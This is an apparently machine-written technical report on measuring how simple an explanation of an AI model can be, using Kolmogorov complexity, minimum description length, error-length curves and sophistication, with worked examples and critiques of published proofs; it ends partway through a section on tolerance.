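# How simple an explanation of an AI model's behaviour can be, and how to measure it

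## The question and the ideas it rests on

Interpretability research tries to explain trained AI systems in terms people can follow. These systems need explaining because nobody writes their rules by hand. The most common kind, the neural network, is a long sequence of arithmetic steps containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights on examples until the network's outputs are good. An engineer can look up every weight and still have no idea why the network turned down a particular loan application.

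An explanation helps only if it is true to the system and short enough to take in, and those demands may conflict. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) raised this concern early. People often build complex models to express hypotheses they could not have specified concisely, so it is odd to expect a short summary to explain such a model. Settling whether the demands conflict requires a measure of length. Length could be measured in pages, rules, weights, bits or minutes of study, and these measures can rank the same two explanations differently.

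### The model's minimum and the reader's maximum

Two separate limits decide whether a usable explanation exists. The model's behaviour sets a minimum length, below which no explanation can reproduce that behaviour closely enough. The reader sets a maximum length, above which nobody can follow the explanation in the time available. Let L_min(f, D, ε) be the length of the shortest explanation that departs from a model f by at most ε on a set of inputs D, and let R be the greatest length the reader can follow. An adequate explanation exists only if

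L_min(f, D, ε) ≤ R.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee success, since a short text can still baffle its reader.

A model's weights, together with the code that runs them, are a perfectly accurate explanation of its behaviour. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, calculated how long a person would take to read the weights. A model with 7 billion weights, small by the standards of 2026, takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per weight. A person reading English day and night at 238 words a minute reads about 4 billion bits in a year, so reading the weights at that rate would take fourteen years. Memorising them would be even harder, since the record for reciting digits of pi is 70,000, which is at most 233,000 bits.

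Those figures put a very generous upper limit on R. At the low end, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) defends sparse models, which use few features, because people can handle at most seven items at once, give or take two. Between these extremes, R depends on the reader's job. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) contrast someone making a decision at a hospital bedside, who has little time for study, with a scientist who can inspect a model for hours or days. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) counts a function as interpretable if its shortest program has at most k bits, with k chosen to suit the reader. Rao also proves lower bounds on the model's minimum, as do Suzuki and Wang.

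### Models, policies and faithfulness

In this report, a model is any trained system that maps inputs to outputs. If the outputs are actions, such as moves in a game or commands to a robot's motors, the model is called a policy. An explanation is a description that lets someone work out some or all of what the model does.

Suppose a lender trains a network to approve or decline loans. An analyst looks at its decisions on 1,000 past applications and offers a rule: decline anyone who earns under £40,000 or owes more than £20,000, and approve everyone else. The rule matches the network on 990 of them. Behavioural faithfulness is how closely the outputs an explanation predicts match the model's actual outputs on a stated set of inputs. It also depends on how error is measured. Rao separates expected error, an average over the inputs that normally arrive, from worst-case error, the largest gap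 on any input. The analyst's rule has an expected error of 1 percent on these applications, but its worst-case error is the maximum possible because it predicts the opposite of the network's decision for ten applicants.

Suppose the network never uses income, but instead uses the applicant's postcode, which happened to track income closely among past applicants. The rule keeps its 990 matches, but it has little mechanistic faithfulness because it describes steps that the network does not take. The two would disagree about a well-paid applicant from a poor district. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this property "explanatory faithfulness". In their definition, the intermediate values in the explanation should closely match those inside the network at each layer, over a given distribution of data. They add that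 one can interpret a network only at a chosen precision and under a chosen measure of precision. A claim that an explanation is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it states both.

### Bits, codes and Kolmogorov complexity

One bit answers one yes-or-no question, and n bits pick out one of 2ⁿ possibilities. A code gives each possibility its own string of bits, called a codeword. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where each one ends. This limits how many codewords can be short. If the lengths are l₁, l₂ and so on, the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all codewords cannot exceed 1, so shortening one codeword eventually means lengthening others.

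A code is shortest on average when it gives the shortest codewords to the most likely events. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of a race among eight horses, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. Codewords of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 6 bits identify the winner in 2 bits on average, while codewords of equal length need 3 bits. In general, the ideal codeword length for an event of probability p is −log₂ p bits.

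Probabilities are no help with some highly regular objects. The digits of pi look evenly spread, so a code that relies on their frequencies needs about 33 billion bits for the first ten billion of them. A program that sums a well-known series produces the same digits and fits on a few lines. Kolmogorov complexity, K, builds on this observation. The K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. For a function f, as Rao writes it,

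K(f) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = f(x) for every input x },

where U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and |p| is the length of the program p.

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second comes from fair coin tosses, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than the sequence itself. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern, and can be compressed to roughly 7,200 bits, according to the formula for code lengths. Most sequences are like the second, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

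The invariance theorem limits how much K can depend on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant c such that the two values of K differ by at most c for every object. To see why, suppose we put a Python interpreter written in Lisp in front of the shortest Python program for f. The result is a Lisp program for f, longer by the length of the interpreter, and the same interpreter works for every f.

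How reassuring this is depends on the size of c. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which is negligible compared with the text of *War and Peace*. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) notes that in practice the constant can be arbitrarily large. For example, someone who wants a particular network to look simple can design a language with that network as a built-in command, so that one symbol describes it. The theorem still holds, because c now includes the entire network. Even a constant of a few hundred bits matters when explanations are short enough for people to understand, because it may be as long as the explanation.

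No program can compute K for every object. If one could, a second program could use it to go through the strings in order and print the first whose K exceeds some number B. Writing B into the second program takes about 2 log₂ B bits and the rest of it has a fixed length, so for a large enough B the whole program is shorter than B bits. It would then print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. People can still bound K from above by finding any program that prints the object, since K is at most that program's length.

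### Minimum description length

Most explanations leave some behaviour unaccounted for, and the minimum description length rule, MDL, puts a price on the remainder. Given data D, it selects the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number needed to write down the data once the hypothesis is known. If H assigns probabilities to data, then L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H).

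In a small example based on the lender's network, the data are the network's 1,000 decisions, and the applications are already known. In the language used here, a rule is a list of lines. Each line uses 2 bits for one of four features, 1 bit for "above" or "below", 7 bits for one of 128 thresholds and 1 bit for a decision, for a total of 11 bits. Every rule also needs 5 bits for the number of lines and 7 bits for its error rate to the nearest percent. At an error rate of 1 percent, each decision that matches the rule takes 0.0145 bits to encode, and each one that doesn't takes 6.64 bits.

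| Explanation | Exceptions | Bits for the rule | Bits for the decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, decisions listed singly | none | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One line, on income | 50 | 23 | 286 | 309 |
| Two lines, on income and debt | 10 | 34 | 81 | 115 |
| Thirty lines | 0 | 342 | 0 | 342 |

MDL selects the two-line rule, but the choice depends on how many decisions there are to describe. If the error rates stay the same, the thirty-line rule gives the shortest total description from about 3,800 applications onward. At 100,000 applications, its total is 342 bits, compared with more than 8,000 for the two-line rule. Grünwald points out that the hypothesis MDL selects may grow more complex as data accumulate. This is sensible for prediction, but a rule selected this way can become too complex to work as an explanation, because the total doesn't include how hard the rule is for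 a reader to understand.

The 11 bits per line are also a free choice. Grünwald concedes that L(H) can be large under one code and small under another, and describes a refined version of MDL that sets the code according to how flexible a whole family of hypotheses is. Formulas with the same number of adjustable parameters can differ in flexibility. Two formulas from psychophysics, y = axᵇ and y = a ln(x + b), have two parameters each, but when researchers generated small samples from the logarithmic formula, the power formula still fitted better in 67 percent of trials. Because K cannot be computed, practical MDL uses restricted languages in which someone can actually find the shortest description. As a result, some regularities go unnoticed. For example, the lender's language has no line for "debts above half of income".

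### Four things an explanation may describe

A bit count means little unless we know what the bits describe. They could describe the model's *input-output function*, in which case any program that gives the right outputs is an adequate description.

The *weights* contain more information than the function the network computes. Together with the code that runs the network, they determine the function, but different weights can produce the same function. For example, reordering the 100 units in a layer, along with their connections, changes no output, yet recording their order takes about 525 bits.

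Another candidate is the network's *activity on one input*. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, measured this for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. At one layer, the model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, by 768 numbers, which take 5,376 bits at 7 bits each. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites this activity as a few items from a large learned dictionary, used 65 items out of 25,000. Each item takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits for its strength, so the 65 items take about 1,405 bits. The rewriting loses some detail, and the total leaves out the dictionary, which the sender must transmit once. A record of the activity on one token also isn't enough to predict what the model will do with the next.

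Finally, an explanation may describe the *computation*, the steps that lead from input to output. For example, one program can add the whole numbers from 1 to n by looping through them, and another can multiply n by n + 1 and halve the result. Both have the same input-output function but use different steps. Behavioural faithfulness is enough to explain the function, but explaining the computation also requires mechanistic faithfulness.

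### What it means to follow an explanation

An explanation's length in bits doesn't measure how easily a person can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. The human side is usually described as simulatability, a term from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). For Lipton, a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the prediction. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton argues that human capacity is limited enough to confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. No family of models is therefore inherently interpretable, since a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

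Lipton also noted that simulatability may refer to the size of the whole model or to the work behind one prediction. A lender's decision tree that is ten yes-or-no questions deep can contain 1,023 different questions, but each applicant answers only ten of them. It is therefore easy to check a single refusal but hard to know the lender's whole policy.

Doshi-Velez and Kim turned the idea into experiments. In forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would produce a different one. Simulatability can then be measured by how well a person with the explanation predicts the model's output on new inputs. How to score these predictions remains unsettled. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020)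 found no standard protocol. One earlier study had scored the distance between people's estimates and a linear model's output, while the 2020 paper's survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions.

### Four tests of a measure

A principled measure of an explanation's length should pass four tests:

- It does not hang on an arbitrary choice of notation.
- Someone can compute it, or at least bound it.
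- It comes with a stated degree of faithfulness on stated inputs.
- It predicts what people can follow.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of notation only up to a constant. Upper bounds on it can be computed, but exact values in general cannot. As defined above, it requires perfect agreement on every input, so it needs an allowance for error before it can be applied to approximate explanations. MDL in a restricted language is computable and specifies the inputs it covers, but it depends on the notation. Counting weights is the easiest method, but units that never affect an output inflate the count.

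The hardest test for a measure of simplicity to pass on paper is predicting what people can follow. Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for interpretability. They respond to the objection that a long explanation may be easy if it is repetitive by pointing out that a million copies of "01" have a one-line equivalent, and they count the length of that equivalent. This supports using the length of the shortest version as a lower limit, but it does not make bits a measure of difficulty. Doshi-Velez and Kim prefer to count "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation, but a chunk may be a single feature or a whole worked example, which carries far more information. What counts as a chunk also depends on expertise, since a clinician may take in as one unit what a layperson has to read as a list of diseases.

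They advise using a stand-in such as sparsity only after experiments on people have validated it. Researchers have often used stand-ins before doing that validation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) makes its decision trees simulatable by capping their depth, and searches for short formulas with the same aim. Both choices are sensible, but they assume that shorter trees and formulas are easier for people to follow, which only experiments on people can establish.

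## The shortest explanation within a given error

The condition L_min(f, D, ε) ≤ R needs a definition of L_min that covers every kind of explanation, not only lists of thresholds. Rao provides one based on Kolmogorov complexity. Let E(f, g) be the error of an explanation g of a model f, either averaged over a distribution of inputs or taken at the worst input. Rao then defines two functions:

ε_f(k) = the least E(f, g) among all g with K(g) ≤ k,

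κ_f(δ) = the least K(g) among all g with E(f, g) ≤ δ.

ε_f(k) is the smallest error achievable with at most k bits, and κ_f(δ) is the fewest bits needed to reach error δ or less. Each determines the other, since ε_f(k) ≤ δ exactly when κ_f(δ) ≤ k. On a graph of error against length, they form a single error-length curve. The curve never rises as length grows, because a higher limit on length still allows every shorter explanation.

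The lender's network already has three points on or above its curve. Explanations written in the threshold language had an error of 5 percent at 23 bits, 1 percent at 34 bits and zero at 342 bits. The true curve may be lower, since a general programming language might express the same decisions in fewer bits. Any amount by which it is higher is at most the length of a program that interprets the threshold language.

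MDL would pick the point on this curve where the bits for the rule plus the bits for its exceptions are fewest. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, argue for setting the error first and then minimising the length, because MDL's sum suits noisy data, whereas anyone with a trained network can compute exactly what it does. The user can therefore decide how much error to tolerate.

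### What zero error costs

If an explanation g has a worst-case error of zero, then g and f agree on every input, so they are the same function. The shortest program for that function has K(f) bits by definition, so κ_f(0) = K(f).

Rao's "complexity gap theorem" states that an explanation g shorter than K(f) by more than some constant c must differ from the model f on at least one input. If g matched f everywhere, K(g) would equal K(f), so the theorem holds even without the constant. The theorem doesn't establish how many inputs g gets wrong, or by how much. A model with a million possible inputs might differ from a far shorter explanation on only one of them.

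K(f) depends on the function, not on the weights that compute it. A network with a billion 8-bit weights takes up 8 billion bits, but it might only output the parity of ten input bits (1 if the number of 1s is odd, 0 if it is even). The Python program `lambda x:sum(x)%2` computes the same function in 17 characters, or 136 bits. If training had left the network wrong on three of the 1,024 possible inputs, 28 bits would be enough to identify them, and a little more code would change the program's output on those inputs to match the network's. The size of a network is an upper limit on K(f), but K(f) may be far lower.

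The steps inside that network may still be very complicated. Suzuki and Wang point out that the function to explain can include a model's internal values as well as its output. Measured this way, even a network that computes parity could have a K in the billions. Requiring an explanation to be faithful to the model's mechanism can therefore make the shortest explanation far longer. The results below mostly concern behaviour alone.

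An explanation with fewer than K(f) bits can have an expected error of zero if some inputs never occur, although Rao claims otherwise. For example, a model might output 0 whenever the first of its ten input bits is 0, and otherwise look up its answer in a table of 512 coin tosses. K(f) is then almost certainly around 500 bits or more. But if every input that arrives begins with 0, the much shorter explanation "always 0" has an expected error of zero.

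Rao rebuilds f from the short explanation plus corrections for the missing inputs, and assumes that the result would be shorter than K(f), but the corrections can be as long as f. The true minimum length for zero expected error is the K of the simplest function that agrees with f on every input that can occur. An explanation of that length is useful to an auditor as long as the kinds of input stay the same. If the lender starts to receive a new kind of application, the explanation may be wrong about every application of that kind.

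### How many bits a random function needs

A yes-or-no function of n input bits is a table of 2ⁿ answers, so ten input bits give 1,024 answers. Suppose a coin toss decides each answer. Rao claims that, with high probability, every explanation of up to about 2ⁿ − n bits gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. For ten input bits, that would cover explanations of up to about 1,014 bits.

A simple method does better by storing the first 768 entries and using one more bit to record the more common answer among the other 256. That answer is wrong for at most 128 inputs, so the error is at most 1/8. The explanation takes 769 bits plus a fixed piece of code that looks up the entries. The length of this code hardly matters for larger tables. With 20 input bits, the method uses 786,433 bits, well below Rao's threshold of about 1,048,556.

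The mistake comes near the end of Rao's proof. The chance that one fixed explanation matches a random table on at least three quarters of its entries is at most e^(−2ⁿ/8), or about 2^(−0.18 × 2ⁿ). Rao multiplies this by the number of explanations, which is close to 2^(2ⁿ), and treats the product as tiny when it is enormous. The argument works only for explanations of up to about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits.

Counting tables gives the right figure. Let

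h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)

be the binary entropy of δ. For δ up to 1/2, at most 2^(h(δ)·2ⁿ) tables differ from a given explanation on a fraction δ or less of their entries, so each explanation can serve at most that many tables. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations of at most k bits. Together they serve fewer than 2^(k+1+h(δ)·2ⁿ) tables, out of 2^(2ⁿ) in all. They can't serve most tables until k reaches about

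(1 − h(δ)) · 2ⁿ.

With δ = 1/4 and ten input bits, h(δ) is 0.811 and the formula gives 193 bits. Fewer than one table in a thousand has an explanation of 182 bits or less at that error.

| Error allowed | Entries to store, guessing the rest | Bits for a typical random table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 1/16 | 896 | 679 |
| 1/8 | 768 | 467 |
| 1/4 | 512 | 193 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Vereshchagin and Vitányi show in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* that the figures in the last column are attainable, up to a term that grows with the logarithm of the table's length. The method is to agree on a list of tables such that every possible table lies within δ of one on the list, and then to send only that table's position. A list of roughly 2^((1−h(δ))·2ⁿ) tables is long enough, and a short program can generate it, though the program may take an extremely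 long time to run. So no yes-or-no function needs a much longer description than a typical random one does.

The count is useful for comparison because it gives the length an explanation would need if a model's behaviour had no pattern at all. Networks are not trained to reproduce coin tosses in practice, and coin tosses arguably leave nothing to explain.

### Shannon's curve and the curve of one model

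The formula 1 − h(δ) comes from rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded. The theory gives the minimum number of bits per symbol a sender needs if the receiver's copy may contain a given average error. For fair coin tosses, this minimum is 1 − h(δ) bits per toss. However, Shannon's results describe averages over a random source, whereas a trained model is a single object.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi's version applies to single objects. For a string x, they define r_x(δ) as the complexity of the simplest string that differs from x in at most a fraction δ of its positions. If x lists a model's answers to every possible input, r_x(δ) is the same as κ_f(δ), apart from small terms, when every input counts equally toward the error. They also prove that averaging these curves over a suitable random source gives Shannon's curve.

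Individual curves can look very different from the average. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that almost any shape within certain limits belongs to some string, and they construct one with a long plateau. For a long table of this kind with N entries, an exact description takes about 0.73N bits, and one with an error of 1/6 takes about 0.08N. Allowing an error of 1/3 barely shortens the description further, so cutting it to slightly below 0.08N bits raises the lowest possible error from 1/6 to 1/3.

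Under Rao's theorem of diminishing returns for smooth functions, each extra bit beyond some length reduces the error by no more than the bit before. Rao takes this to mean that small cuts in length don't cause sudden jumps in error. But the theorem is trivially true, because the error reaches zero once an explanation has K(f) bits and stays there. It guarantees nothing about explanations shorter than the model, which are the only ones of interest.

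*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) proves that exactly one of three cases holds when decision trees built from a fixed set of simple tests are used to approximate a yes-or-no concept. Either the trees can't approximate the concept to every accuracy, or they can but no formula based on accuracy limits the depth they need for every distribution of inputs, or one fixed depth is enough for every accuracy and every distribution. So if such a formula exists, however loose the limit it gives, a fixed depth is enough.

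### Smooth models with many inputs

Many models' outputs change gradually as their inputs change. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Rao describes such a function to within an error δ, with d inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, by cutting the input space into small cubes and recording one output for each. For a fixed number of inputs, this takes on the order of (L/δ)^d log(L/δ) bits, which is exponential in d. This is only an upper bound, so another description might be much shorter.

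Rao's lower bound was meant to rule that out, but it fails. Rao states it for every L-Lipschitz function, including constant functions, which take only a few bits to describe. Even where the bound holds, it requires only about d log₂(L/δ) bits, which grows in proportion to d. Rao counts regions of the input space but should count functions on that space. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) shows that specifying a smooth function to a given precision can take exponentially more bits than specifying a point in its domain.

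*Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions* (Vozmishchev, 2026) gives a sound lower bound. Take L = 1 and a worst-case error of 0.1, and measure the distance between two inputs by the largest change in any one feature. Cutting the range of each feature in half gives 2^d cells. In each cell, the function can either stay at zero or form a pyramid with a height of 0.25 at the centre. Every combination gives a function that is smooth enough. Any two of these functions differ by 0.25 at the centre of some cell, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both.

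There are 2^(2^d) such functions, and each needs its own explanation. Fewer than 2^(2^d) strings are shorter than 2^d bits, so at least one function needs an explanation of at least 2^d bits. That is 1,024 bits for ten features, about a million for twenty and over a billion for thirty. For a general L and δ, with L at least 8δ and δ below 1/2, Vozmishchev proves that some function needs at least (L/8δ)^d bits. The proof relies only on counting strings, so it holds in every language.

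The result shows that some smooth functions are hard to describe, but it doesn't show that any particular trained model is one of them. It also depends on measuring error in the worst case. With twenty features, a pyramid fills so little of its cell that its average height is about 0.012. On uniformly random inputs, "always 0" therefore has an average error of at most about 0.012 for every function in the family, including those that need a million bits at a worst-case error of 0.1. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) uses averaging systematically, approximating smooth functions with low-degree polynomials. A polynomial of fixed degree m in d variables has on the order of d^m coefficients, far fewer than 2^d when d is large.

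Real inputs also tend to occupy a small part of the space. Rao gives the example of data with 1,000 features that lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, which reduces the exponent from 1,000 to 10. With L/δ = 10, that still leaves around ten billion cubes, far more than anyone could read.

### Explaining one neighbourhood

A local explanation has to match the model only near one input, x₀. This can suit a refused applicant who cares only about people in similar circumstances. At any given length, the worst-case error of the best local explanation is no larger than that of the best global one, because a global explanation also covers the inputs near x₀.

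Rao claims that about log(Lr/δ) bits are enough to explain the model in a neighbourhood of any radius r. When r is at most δ/L, a short explanation exists because every output in the neighbourhood is within δ of f(x₀), so the reader needs only that number. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao splits the space into small regions and describes a program that returns the right constant for each. But the program has to store those constants, and Rao's count leaves them out. In the worst case there are about (Lr/δ)^d of them, so the length of the explanation still grows exponentially with the dimension d.

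With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the guaranteed neighbourhood extends 0.1 in either direction along each feature, so with twenty features it fills about one part in 100 trillion of the space. A letter telling an applicant that "people like you score about 0.4" can be short because it applies to almost nobody else. It may apply to more people where the model's output changes slowly, but someone has to check that for each model.

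Suzuki and Wang prove that, for models that generate text or images, sometimes even one input has no short exact explanation. An exact description of the probabilities Q that a model gives to every possible output for a prompt x lets us encode the correct output y in about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The description and the encoded output together are enough to reproduce y, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that produces y from x.

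If that program takes 10,000 bits and the model's probabilities allow an encoding of 2,000 bits, the description must take about 8,000. If the output is mostly unpredictable and its encoding takes 9,900 bits, the theorem requires only about 100 bits of description. The theorem therefore requires a long description only when the right answers are complex and the model predicts them well. It also covers only exact descriptions of the probabilities, and Suzuki and Wang leave approximate ones to future work.

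### Does the mathematics make regulation impossible?

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error. In the proof, Rao considers a model whose K(f) exceeds what people can handle. Any explanation shorter than K(f) must have some error, and Rao infers that this error becomes significant when the model is complex enough.

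The proof begins by linking capability to complexity. If developers face no restrictions, some may build models with a very large K(f), but it doesn't follow that K(f) is very large for every capable model. Whether capable policies have short descriptions is disputed. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their result applies only if the task itself is complex. They accept that a short program that performed the task well would avoid the problem, but they doubt that one exists, because computers generated text poorly before large language models.

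Rao's limit of k bits is a reasonable necessary condition for an explanation to be interpretable, provided that k depends on the reader's knowledge and tools.

The existence of some error doesn't imply that the error is significant. Rao's lower limit on the worst-case error is the smallest distance between a correct output and any other possible output. This distance depends on the kind of output and doesn't grow with the model's complexity. If outputs can be any real number, it is zero.

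Suppose a credit score is a simple formula plus an adjustment of at most 0.0001 taken from a vast random table. K(f) can be as large as the table, yet the formula alone is never wrong by more than 0.0001. With yes-or-no outputs, a single disagreement makes the worst-case error as large as possible, but the average error can still be tiny. For example, if a model follows a simple rule for all but 1,000 randomly chosen cases out of a billion, listing the exceptions takes more than 21,000 bits, but the rule alone is wrong in only one case in a million.

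The laws may not require what the theorem rules out. Rao cites the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to "interpret the system's output". Babic and Cohen (2024) quote the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither phrase sets a maximum length or a maximum error, or requires an explanation of the model's entire input-output function.

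A weaker conclusion does follow from the definition of κ_f. If a regulator demands an explanation of at most k bits with an error of at most δ, no one can comply for a model with κ_f(δ) > k. Regulators therefore have good reason to state which inputs an explanation must cover and how much error they will accept. Rao recommends the same, with different requirements for different purposes. An auditor checking for discrimination and an applicant contesting a refusal need different inputs covered, and neither needs all of them.

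### Using a quantity nobody can compute

One objection to the whole approach is that κ_f, like K, is uncomputable in general, but people can find upper bounds for both. In principle, one can run all programs side by side and keep the shortest one found so far that matches the model to within δ. The length of this program never increases and eventually reaches the true minimum, although nobody can tell when it has.

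In practice, people can use ordinary compression software to trace the curve for an individual object, as de Rooij and Vitányi did in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*. In one experiment of this kind, researchers added random noise to a black-and-white picture of a cross. An exact description of the noisy picture took about 3,100 bits. At about 250 bits, the best description found differed from the clean cross in only three pixels. Beyond that point, the curve fell much more slowly.

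A short explanation with a small measured error puts an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. If a search finds no short explanation, one may still exist, because the search could have missed it. A counting argument shows that most random tables, and some smooth functions, have no short explanation, but it can't show that a particular trained network has none. Showing that requires restricting explanations to a language in which lower bounds on length can be proved.

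### Choosing a language and a reader

Another objection concerns the constant in the invariance theorem. For explanations short enough to follow, it can decide which of two models looks simpler.

Parity shows how large the effect can be when the languages are restricted. The Python program for ten bits has 17 characters. A decision tree that tests one bit at a time needs 1,024 leaves, because every path must test all ten bits. If a path skipped the seventh bit, for example, flipping that bit would change the parity but lead to the same leaf, so the leaf would be wrong in one of the two cases.

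Allowing some error helps the tree very little. A leaf reached without checking every bit is wrong on exactly half of the inputs that reach it, so an error of 1/4 still requires at least 513 leaves. A tree with 513 leaves can reach the same accuracy on any random table by storing half the table and guessing the rest, so measured by tree size, one of the simplest functions looks as complex as a random one.

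Small changes to the language can remove the difficulty. If branches of the tree may merge again, the diagram only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so it needs 19 questions instead of 1,023. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2011) reports that merged diagrams for parity grow in proportion to the number of bits, while formulas in two standard formats that combine conditions with "and" and "or" grow exponentially. Loops have a similar effect. Vozmishchev wrote the same approximating formula in 1,878 bits with a loop and in 70,343 bits without one.

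One way to make comparisons between explanations fair is to choose and state a language before comparing them. This stops anyone from choosing a language afterwards to make a favoured model look simple, though the results may not carry over to another language. The language should also suit the reader. A decision tree suits someone who has to work through questions on paper, but it is a poor choice for someone who knows what "odd" means and could follow a shorter explanation that uses the word.

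A more principled reply is to count only what the reader doesn't already know. The conditional complexity K(f | z) is the length of the shortest program for f when the program can consult z without z adding to its length. Here z is the reader's knowledge, such as arithmetic, a programming language or the lender's standard affordability test. "Apply the usual test, but ignore student debt" may be a complete explanation for someone who knows that test, but an applicant who doesn't know it needs an explanation that includes it. De Rooij and Vitányi extend error-length curves to side information of this kind, and Gauderis and colleagues hold that an explanation's complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and abilities.

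K(f | z) still depends on the language of the program, so conditioning doesn't remove the constant. However, it turns part of an arbitrary choice into a factual claim about what the reader already knows. Someone could still make a network look simple by putting the whole network into z, but this would amount to claiming that the reader already knows the network, which a few test questions would check.

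## Structure, randomness and running time

Even when it leaves out what the reader already knows, description length can mislead, because it counts all the remaining bits alike and ignores the computation needed to use them. A table of coin tosses has about the highest K that a table of its size can have, although there is almost nothing in it to understand. Perfect chess has a very low K, because a short program can search every possible continuation, but nobody could run that program to the end.

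### Separating pattern from noise

*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) uses a cup of coffee to show what a better measure should do. The cup is easy to describe just after someone pours in cream, when the cream sits on top of the coffee, and again once the two have mixed. In between, tendrils of cream make it much harder to describe. K, however, is highest for the mixed cup, because the exact positions of the particles look random. A measure of interesting complexity should be low at the start and end and high in between.

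In 1974, Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate the interesting part of a string x, its regularities, from everything else. His method describes x in two parts. The first gives a set S of strings that contains x, which captures the regularities. The second gives the position of x in a list of S, which takes log₂|S| bits and captures the rest. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* (Vereshchagin and Vitányi, 2004) gives the example of a record of the planets' movements, where the first part would contain the laws of gravity and the second the particular conditions observed.

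The structure function gives the fewest bits needed for the position when the set itself may take up to α bits:

h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ α }.

The two parts together fully describe x, so α + h_x(α) can't fall below K(x) by more than a constant.

For example, take ten copies of 01 followed by 20 coin tosses:

01010101010101010101 11010001100101110010

A small language for describing sets can be used in place of K. The first bit of a description records whether the set has any restriction. If so, 2 bits give a pattern, 5 bits give how many copies of it come at the start, and 5 more give how many of the bits after those copies are also fixed. Those fixed bits are then written out in full.

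| Set | Bits for the set | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40-bit strings | 1 | 40 | 41 |
| Ten copies of 01, then anything | 13 | 20 | 33 |
| Ten copies of 01, the first ten tosses, then anything | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| This string alone | 33 | 0 | 33 |

The structure function stays at 40 until the set's description can be 13 bits long, when it drops to 20. After that it falls by one for each extra bit, because each extra bit copies one coin toss into the description. Vereshchagin and Vitányi count the description length of the simplest set that reaches the lowest total, here 13 bits, as the meaningful information in the string, which leaves 20 bits of noise.

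Moshe Koppel called this quantity sophistication. In the version that Aaronson and colleagues give,

soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : x ∈ S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c },

where c is a tolerance, the number of bits by which the two-part description may exceed the shortest one. Despite its high K, a typical random table has a sophistication near zero, because "all tables of this size" is a simple set and the table is an ordinary member of it. A table filled with zeros also has a sophistication near zero, since the set containing only that table is simple too.

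Sophistication suggests a different kind of explanation, which describes the regularities and states that the rest has none. Vereshchagin and Vitányi compare this to transmitting a picture of rain by sending the word "rain" and letting the receiver place the drops at random. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, likewise treats the unstructured parts of a network as if they were random. Whether this is enough depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who knows only the 13-bit set will get about ten of the 40 bits wrong. If a lender's network decided borderline cases with equally little pattern, knowing that might satisfy an auditor, but an applicant would still want to know the decision.

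### How much tolerance to allow

Sophistication can depend on the tolerance c, and the string does not determine which value of c is right. In the example, sophistication is 13 bits for any tolerance from 0 to 7. At a tolerance of 8, the set of all 40-bit strings qualifies, since its total is 41 bits, and sophistication drops to 1 bit.

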